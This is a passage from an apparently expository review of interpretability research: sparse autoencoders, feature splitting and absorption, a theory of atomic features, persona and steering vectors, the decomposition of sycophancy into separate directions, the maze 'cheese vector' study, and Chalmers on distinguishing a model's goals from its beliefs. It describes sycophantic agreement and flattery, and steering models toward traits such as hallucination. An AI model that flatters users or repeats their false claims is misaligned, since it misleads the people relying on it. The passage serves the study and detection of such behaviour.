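| IHT, 4 steps | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 16 steps | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Extra steps clearly helped for CLIP. For Qwen, 16 steps of IHT did worse than a single pass, and only matching pursuit gave a large improvement. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large values in the language model's activations, which matching pursuit removes first. All the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen's activations, so the difference would not have been visible from explained variance.

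An SAE can rebuild activations well without finding the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several kinds of SAE on artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and some could occur only when a more general one was present. Matching-pursuit SAEs rebuilt the activations best but were poor at recovering the features. With fewer dimensions, they rebuilt the activations even better but recovered the features even worse. A flexible encoder can apparently use accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit.

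The best SAEs in this benchmark detected features with an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true occurrences that are detected, and a perfect score is 1. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. So linear probes can be accurate despite superposition when the test data resemble the training data. The SAEs' weak results also can't come from non-linear features, because every activation in the benchmark was a sum of feature directions.

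### One feature or two?

Even with a better encoder, the sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary entry for a combination over separate entries for its parts. Suppose red adds (1, 0) to the activation and square adds (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). A dictionary with separate entries for red and square represents it with two values of 1, which add up to 2. A dictionary with a "red square" entry pointing along (0.71, 0.71) represents it with a single value of 1.41. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the second uses one entry instead of two and has a smaller penalty.

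With four colours and four shapes, listing every pair takes 16 entries, while listing the colours and shapes separately takes eight. An SAE with room for all 16 can lower its training loss by learning Thorpe's code with one neuron per object. If the training data contain no white stars, the SAE learns no entry for them.

The incentive remains even if the strengths vary. Suppose the activation is (1, 0.5), with red at full strength and square at half. With separate entries for "red" and "square", the coefficients are 1 and 0.5. If the dictionary also has a "red square" entry, the same activation can be written as 0.71 of that entry plus 0.5 of "red". Both codes use two entries, but the sum of the coefficients falls from 1.5 to 1.21.

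*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, an online post, argues that the sparsity penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of individual features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports this outcome for artificial data about colours and shapes, inspired by Olah's note. But if every object has exactly one colour and one shape, a list of colour-shape pairs is the sparser description of the data. Learning these pairs is wrong only if the observer wanted separate colour and shape features that also apply to other combinations.

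An SAE trained on rich data can give entries to only some combinations of attributes, most likely the common ones, because the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to list. Ten attributes with four values each need 40 entries if each value gets its own, but 1,048,576 if each combination does.

Recovering features also depends on how many entries may be active at once. If an SAE may use only one entry per object, it cannot represent a colour and a shape separately. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when this number is too low or too high, SAEs mix features that tend to occur together. It concluded that most SAEs in use allow too few active entries.

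### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a dictionary has the eight entries for single colours and shapes plus one for "red square". The sparsest code uses the extra entry for red squares and the "red" entry for all other red objects. Anyone who uses the "red" entry to detect red objects will therefore miss the red squares. Researchers call this *absorption*, because the specific entry has absorbed part of the general one. In *splitting*, a related change, several specific entries in a larger dictionary replace one general entry in a smaller one.

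In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) observed both effects in an embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs of different sizes and looked for entries that detect the first letters of a word. The table shows how often the entry for words beginning with "a" was active on three groups of such words.

| Entries in the SAE | Words beginning with "ab" | With "ap" | With "as" |
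|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle SAE had separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each also contained part of the direction for "a". The largest SAE had these specific entries as well as a general one that worked almost everywhere. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active entries as the largest, the middle SAE no longer lacked the general entry. This agrees with the warning in *Sparse but Wrong* that too few active entries cause features to mix.

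Other entries split into less closely related parts. In an SAE with 4,096 entries, one entry responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy and film franchise. The largest SAE had separate entries for these.

Results like these make it doubtful that any one dictionary is the correct list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, challenges the idea that SAEs find a unique and complete set of basic features. One of its techniques, SAE stitching, is meant to show that the dictionaries are incomplete.

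### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that basic, or *atomic*, features may exist even though SAEs of different sizes learn different features. They assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most *k* out of *m* fixed directions, with no negative weights. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough that no two sets of *k* features produce the same activation.

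Their first theorem compares this atomic dictionary with any dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly and meets the same requirement of distinct directions. If the inputs include every combination of *k* features, with sufficiently varied values, such a dictionary must use at least *k* active features on some input. If it has the same size and the same *k*, it is the atomic dictionary. If it has fewer entries, it must use at least 2*k* features on some input.

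Peng and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This person would need two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree", to describe a tree on its own, instead of the one word used in ordinary English.

The proof of the result about smaller dictionaries links each atomic direction to the entries in the rival dictionary that help rebuild it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2*k* features, each atomic direction can be paired with its own entry, so the rival cannot have fewer entries than there are atomic directions.

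The theorem is of limited help with "red square". It assumes distinct directions, which excludes a dictionary with entries for "red", "square" and "red square", because the third direction is a combination of the other two. An SAE can still learn such a dictionary. Coloured shapes also break the theorem's condition on the inputs, because no object is both red and green. Ordinary text probably breaks it too, since many combinations never occur.

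A second theorem, which the paper calls the recovery principle, covers SAEs that have too few dictionary entries and reconstruct activations only approximately. With the right number of active entries, such an SAE should learn the most common atomic features first, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. The theorem requires that any two features sometimes occur apart. Its guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

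A third theorem extends this to general and specific features such as "dog" and "poodle", where the second occurs only with the first. In this case, even the theory does not determine the directions uniquely. For example,

1 × dog + 0.5 × poodle = 1.5 × dog + 0.5 × (poodle − dog).

Both descriptions use two features that are active on the same inputs, but they assign different directions to "poodle". An observer could therefore identify when a feature is active and still be unsure which direction to use for steering.

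### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. The theory predicts that larger SAEs will keep many features of smaller ones. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE for the same model.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share features. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions with the most variance, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

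The last prediction is that large enough SAEs will have both general and specific features. In tests on word beginnings, places and biological species, detection at every level was best, on average, in SAEs of the two largest sizes.

These matches are far too frequent to be accidental, but they do not show that the features are atomic. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, though they also tried other thresholds. The direction for "red square" in the earlier example has a cosine of 0.71 with "red", so an equal mixture of two features would count as a match for either. A stricter threshold would exclude equal mixtures, but the entry for "ab" in the SAE with 2,048 entries could still pass, because its cosine with the purer "ab" direction in the largest SAE was about 0.85.

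Features shared between different models would be stronger evidence. About 11,000 of the 131,072 entries (about 8%) in the largest SAE for one model matched an entry for the other with a correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to about 27,000. Peng and colleagues did not find agreement across the full list of entries, although the theory allows rarer features to differ between models.

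All these tests used embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Even a unique sparse description of a residual stream might not match how the model uses the stream. One neuron in the next layer could detect "red" while another detects "red square", each with a single dot product. The model would then use both properties, but a dictionary of atomic features would list only "red".

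### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

These questions affect how to interpret the best-known use of SAEs. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. Earlier studies had used much smaller models, so researchers did not know whether the method would work on a commercial language model.

Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the entries in the smallest SAE were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working entries.

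Many of these entries were easy to interpret. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Steering with some entries changed the model's output in ways that matched their interpretations. These results are still evidence that SAEs can find meaningful and useful directions in a large model.

They don't establish whether the entries are the model's basic features or how many features the model has. Anthropic described its list as incomplete and said it had no rigorous way to check whether the entries faithfully captured the model's computation.

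Peng and colleagues suggest that some of the entries are mixtures. Anthropic found directions for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, near the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. A smaller SAE had a more general direction for San Francisco. On the atomic theory, the specific entries point in similar directions because the sparsity penalty allowed too few active entries, so each one came to include part of the general San Francisco direction.

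Nobody has yet tested this explanation on Claude 3 Sonnet. In one of the embedding models, the median cosine between the entries for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when the SAE grew from 32,768 to 131,072 entries and could use more of them at once. If the explanation is right, the directions for places in San Francisco should separate in the same way in an SAE with a weaker penalty.

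## Directions named after traits and motives

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers get the dictionary first and label its entries afterwards. They can also start from a label, such as "sycophantic", and collect examples with and without that trait. The difference between the average activations on the two sets gives them a direction. Its name may sound like a motive, but the direction may also reflect many other things that the examples with the trait have in common.

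### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions built from a written description of a character trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they collected responses from a model with an instruction to show the trait and from the same model with an instruction to avoid it. The persona vector at a given layer is

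v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it),

where the averages run over the tokens of the responses. To steer the model, they added αv to the residual stream at that layer, with α between 0.5 and 2.5. A language model then scored the new responses for the trait from 0 to 100. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it also graded its own responses.

Zeng and colleagues called a trait *natural* if the model scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A *steerable* trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. Of the 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B, including hyperbole and hallucination, and 7 were steerable in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as "goal-oriented" and "ethical", were natural in both models.

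If a model already shows a trait strongly, steering can increase it only a little. Testing whether the model relies on its "goal-oriented" direction would require subtracting the vector and checking whether the behaviour weakens. Zeng and colleagues did not test negative values systematically, so their experiment provides the least evidence about traits that the models already show reliably.

They then steered Qwen3-8B along two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of general traits, at layer 20 with α = 2.5 for each vector. They called a result *constructive* if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. They called it *destructive* if both fell by more than 20 points, and *dominant* if one stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20.

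| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Each vector came from responses collected for a single trait, so the pairs test new combinations. Both traits were still present in 37% of all pairs, but in only 29% of the pairs with two steerable traits.

The lack of destructive results for natural traits is unsurprising, because the model shows these traits even without their vectors. The failures are harder to explain. Some traits conflict in meaning, and a single answer can hardly be both optimistic and somber. Adding two vectors also disturbs the activation more than adding one. If the two are orthogonal and equally long, their sum is about 1.4 times as long as either. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their results with those from random vectors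 of the same length, so general disruption could explain some of the failures.

Steering one trait can also change another because their directions overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports strongly negative cosines between the directions for opposite traits and a positive cosine between those for "nervous" and "careless". The positive cosine probably arises because descriptions of anxious people often mention inattention.

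Steering has little effect on some traits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that steering towards bullet points or a formal tone worked well in both models tested, Qwen and Llama, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the least effective targets. Steering towards emoji worked well only in Qwen, and steering towards onomatopoeia only in Llama. Language models can usually write a rhyme when asked, so a weak steering effect doesn't mean the model lacks the concept.

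A persona vector may also mix several behaviours. Suppose flattery adds (1, 0) to the activation and agreement adds (0, 1). When instructed to be sycophantic, the model flatters in 90% of its responses and agrees with the user in 80%. With the opposite instruction, it flatters in 10% and agrees in 30%. The persona vector is then (0.8, 0.5), which steers towards both behaviours. A different set of questions might give a sycophancy vector of (0.5, 0.8), and its cosine with the first would still be 0.90.

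A direction's name can also mean different things. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines "sycophantic" as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness, which leaves out flattery. It defines "evil" as actively seeking to harm or manipulate humans, which combines two aims.

### Three behaviours behind one word

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy has separate parts. They distinguished three behaviours. In *sycophantic agreement*, the model repeats a user's false claim, in *genuine agreement* it repeats a true one, and in *sycophantic praise* it gives the user exaggerated praise. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, the response shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

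Their data came from nine sets of arithmetic problems and simple factual statements. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise. To rule out ignorance as a cause of false agreement, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when the user made no claim. They also introduced the user as a professor, so that praise for simple arithmetic would clearly be excessive.

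The direction for each behaviour is the difference between average activations at the end of responses with and without that behaviour. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the dot product with the corresponding direction detected each kind of agreement with an AUC above 0.97.

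Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a model may not use two directions independently even if they differ, so they steered three models along each direction. They added the vectors for sycophantic agreement and praise and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. The table gives the average percentage-point change in the target behaviour across layers, with the largest change in either other behaviour in brackets.

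| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The side effects were usually small, but steering did not separate the behaviours at every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues called a layer selective if steering there changed the target by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour. Between 11% and 63% of layers were selective, depending on the model and behaviour. The measure of praise was also narrow, because the model only had to complete "you are" with an adjective.

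They also removed all the directions for one behaviour from the activations. In later layers, that behaviour became undetectable while the other two remained easy to detect. Steering one behaviour stayed selective when they removed the directions for the other two.

Effects were weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of cases. With a steering strength of 32, compared with 4 in the main experiments, adding the sycophantic-agreement vector raised this rate to 52.7%, and subtracting the vector lowered the rate to 45.3%. Genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points.

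In longer conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, the same kind of steering made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average. The genuine-agreement vector shifted this by only 0.02 turns. The two vectors had more similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed new directions from responses in this benchmark, so the result doesn't show that a single direction covers both kinds of sycophancy.

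### Agreement and truth as two ingredients

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agreement rely on separable representations. Their results are evidence against one overactive agreement signal explaining both. But a network with separate general tendencies to agree and to give true answers could produce the same pattern without any feature for sycophancy.

Suppose agreement with the user adds (1, 0) to the activation and a true answer adds (0, 1). The four possible responses then have these activations:

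| Response | Activation | Reading along (1, −1) | Reading along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Genuine agreement | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Correct disagreement | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Incorrect disagreement | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If the four responses are equally common, the sycophantic-agreement vector is (1, 0) minus the average of the other three, or (0.67, −0.67). The genuine-agreement vector is (0.67, 0.67). The two vectors are orthogonal, and the behaviour each is named after has the highest reading along it. If the early layers have not yet computed which answer is true, the second entry is always zero and the two vectors are identical. The cosine between them therefore falls from 1 to 0 as the network adds information about truth, much as it did in Qwen3-30B.

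This also explains how steering can change one kind of agreement without changing the other. Adding the first vector makes the model more inclined to agree and less inclined to give true answers. If the user's claim is false, both changes make the model more likely to repeat it. If the claim is true, the changes oppose each other and may cancel out, leaving genuine agreement unchanged. Subtracting the second vector makes the model less inclined both to agree and to give true answers, which lowers genuine agreement and can leave sycophantic agreement unchanged. Removing either vector's direction from the activations also leaves the other behaviour detectable.

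Testing the model on questions where the user makes no claim could distinguish the two explanations. If the sycophantic-agreement vector reduces the model's general tendency to give true answers, adding it should make the model less accurate on these questions too. If the vector only increases deference to users, accuracy should stay the same.

### What cosines leave open

A small cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they represent separate motives, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal by default. A single cause may also act through several directions. For example, an early layer might represent how much the model seeks the user's approval, and a later layer might turn this value into both praise and agreement along orthogonal directions. Steering along the praise direction in the later layer could then change praise without changing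 agreement, although both normally have the same cause.

The sycophancy experiments could easily miss a shared cause of praise and false agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied praise independently of whether the user's claim was true, which removed any natural tendency for the two behaviours to occur together. Researchers could look for a shared cause by checking whether the behaviours rise and fall together in ordinary conversations, then trying to change both by intervening in an earlier layer.

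Different directions can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for five traits in two models and concludes that behaviour alone cannot show which concept a vector represents. For example, if the third entry of a stream does not affect later layers, adding (1, 0, 0) has the same result as adding (1, 0, 5). Their cosine is only about 0.2, but they do not represent two different motives.

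A large cosine between two directions doesn't prove that they represent the same motive. "Nervous" and "careless" have overlapping directions, but a person can be one without being the other. Garg and colleagues show that separate probe vectors can read features accurately even when the features' representation vectors are highly correlated.

Cosines also depend on the examples used to compute the directions. At one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed one direction from arithmetic and another, in the same way, from factual claims, and found a cosine of 0.68 between them. The early-layer directions for true and false agreement were more alike than these two directions, even though true and false agreement are different behaviours.

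### Seeing cheese or wanting it

An older experiment on a much smaller network makes it easier to separate detecting something from pursuing it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter convolutional network (not a transformer) that earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

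When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

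Researchers built a "cheese vector" for a maze-solving network by subtracting its activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. For the "top-right vector", they changed a maze so that a path led further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the changed one. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the network much less likely to move towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the top-right vector attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

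In an example maze, using both vectors made the network ignore the cheese and go to the corner. This surprised Mini and colleagues, because nobody had trained the network to behave sensibly with such vectors added. It is still a weak test of whether the vectors can be combined, since both changes make the network more likely to go to the corner. A harder test would strengthen two goals that require different routes.

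Subtracting the cheese vector may also have stopped the network from detecting the cheese without weakening the pull that detected cheese has on it. In two example mazes, the subtraction had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a third it did not. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The failure of the added vector also fits this explanation, because a stronger pull towards cheese should have changed some of the network's decisions, but a second signal that the cheese is there might not.

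Further evidence comes from 11 groups of activations that track the cheese's location. When Mini and colleagues replaced these with activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of mazes, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The network acted as if the cheese were where these activations indicated. A belief about location would have this effect, while a goal would determine what the network does with the location. An intervention that removed only the goal would make the network ignore the cheese while its later layers still represented the cheese's location.

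### Present, expected or aimed at

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives a general account of this gap in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. "Cheese" is a concept, and "the cheese is in the corner" is a proposition. Believing a proposition and wanting it to be true are different attitudes towards it. Detecting the concepts "kill" and "humans" doesn't reveal whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the full proposition is known, the system could hold it as a goal, a prediction or a supposition for the sake of argument.

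Chalmers allows for attitudes that do not require a mind. In this broad sense, a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching a target temperature. A model can therefore have a motive in this sense without feelings or consciousness, but a researcher still has to distinguish the model's goals from its other representations.

One of Chalmers's examples is the dictionary entry for sycophancy that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, just as a person can flatter others without thinking of it as flattery. The entry might reflect a behavioural tendency, a concept or an explicit goal, and he concludes that the published results do not determine which.

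A direction labelled "flattery" has at least three possible meanings:

| What the direction marks | When it should be active |
|---|---|
| Flattery is present | When the model reads or quotes flattery, whoever wrote it |
| Flattery is expected | When a role or story calls for it, even before the flattering words |
| Flattery is aimed at | When the model chooses words because they will flatter this user |

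Steering may not distinguish a direction that marks the text as flattering from one that marks a flattering role. A language model tends to continue a text in the same style, so either activation could make further flattery more likely. Persona vectors are especially likely to include the role, because the method compares a model told to show a trait with one told to avoid it.

Chalmers describes two common principles for deciding what an internal state represents. One is based on the information the state carries, which a probe can test, and the other on how the system uses the state, which an intervention can test. In one of his examples, researchers changed a network's representation of an Othello board so that a black tile became white, and the network's moves changed to suit the new board. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. Researchers could label the probe's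 training data because they knew the true position of every tile, but they have no comparable record of a model's goals.

### Evidence for an aim

The four kinds of evidence in these experiments support different claims.

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the label | The activation carries information about the trait | Something that accompanies the trait, or other features that add up to the same reading |
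| Steering changes the behaviour | Adding the vector is enough to cause the change | The vector is a mixture, or the model normally produces the behaviour in another way |
| Two directions move two behaviours independently | The behaviours can change separately from that layer onwards | A shared cause in an earlier layer |
| Both effects persist in new combinations | The separation doesn't depend on how the examples paired the behaviours | Two separate habits without an aim |

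To show that a model has an aim, researchers also need to show that it changes its methods when its beliefs change. Under a rough principle Chalmers describes, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. For example, someone who compliments a person to win their approval will stop on learning that the person hates compliments, while someone who does it out of habit may continue.

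Researchers could apply this to a "flattery" direction by telling the model about two users, one who enjoys praise and one who finds it condescending. A simple habit of praising people would affect both conversations. If the model seeks approval, it should praise the first user and be more restrained with the second, and strengthening that aim should increase both effects. If adding the vector instead increases praise for both users, the vector probably promotes praise itself rather than the pursuit of approval.

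A model could still pass the test by learning a rule such as "praise users who like praise". The test would be more convincing if approval also depended on something unfamiliar, such as using short sentences or pointing out errors. A direction would be much better evidence of an aim if it reliably produced whatever behaviour the model was told would win approval, rather than only compliments.

### Causes, dispositions or descriptions

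Some researchers hope to find motives as separate causes inside the network. The best support for this view comes from interventions that change one behavior without changing related ones. If an intervention reduces a model's agreement with false claims but leaves genuine agreement and praise unchanged, a developer has a practical reason to treat false agreement as a separate problem, and should not assume that reducing one kind of sycophancy will reduce another.

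But behaviours that can be controlled separately may still share a motive. The same behaviour can also serve different motives. A model might praise a user to gain approval, to follow an instruction or to imitate the style of the conversation. To show that a model has separate motives, researchers would need to find an internal variable that, when changed, affects the different behaviours that serve one aim but not those that serve other aims.

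On another view, motives are dispositions spread across the weights. Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given time, from *dispositional* ones, which usually are not. For example, a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a neural network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. A search of the activations could therefore miss a motive that no input has yet triggered.

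*Personality Vector* (2025) changes a model's personality by merging weights from different models. A model fine-tuned to show a personality trait had nearly the same internal activations as the original model on unrelated maths problems, even though its weights encoded the trait. The maze network also suggests that a goal can be spread across many parts of a model. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more effectively than editing all 11 groups of activations that tracked it, so other parts of the network must also have responded to the cheese.

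Even so, a disposition can affect an output only by changing the activations that produce it. *Personality Vector* found cosines above 0.90 between the activations of models with prompted and fine-tuned personalities, which suggests that prompting and fine-tuning can produce similar active states. These cosines are hard to interpret without a baseline, because closely related models may have similar activations anyway. If the view is right, a high reading can still be evidence of an active motive, but a low reading shows only that the motive was not active in that form on that input.

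The number of motives may also depend on how the model is described, so there may be no single correct count. The two-ingredient example can be described using directions for agreement and truth, or directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement. Both pairs of directions are orthogonal and lie in the same plane, and one pair is a rotation of the other. A sparse decomposition may not be unique either, and Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave the content of those states undetermined.

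An experiment can favour one description over another if they predict different results. For example, "a tendency to agree plus a tendency to give true answers" predicts that steering will affect accuracy when nobody makes a claim, while "deference to users" predicts that it won't. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour under every intervention, there may be no further answer to how many traits there are, but a developer can still ask whether the model will flatter a user who dislikes flattery.
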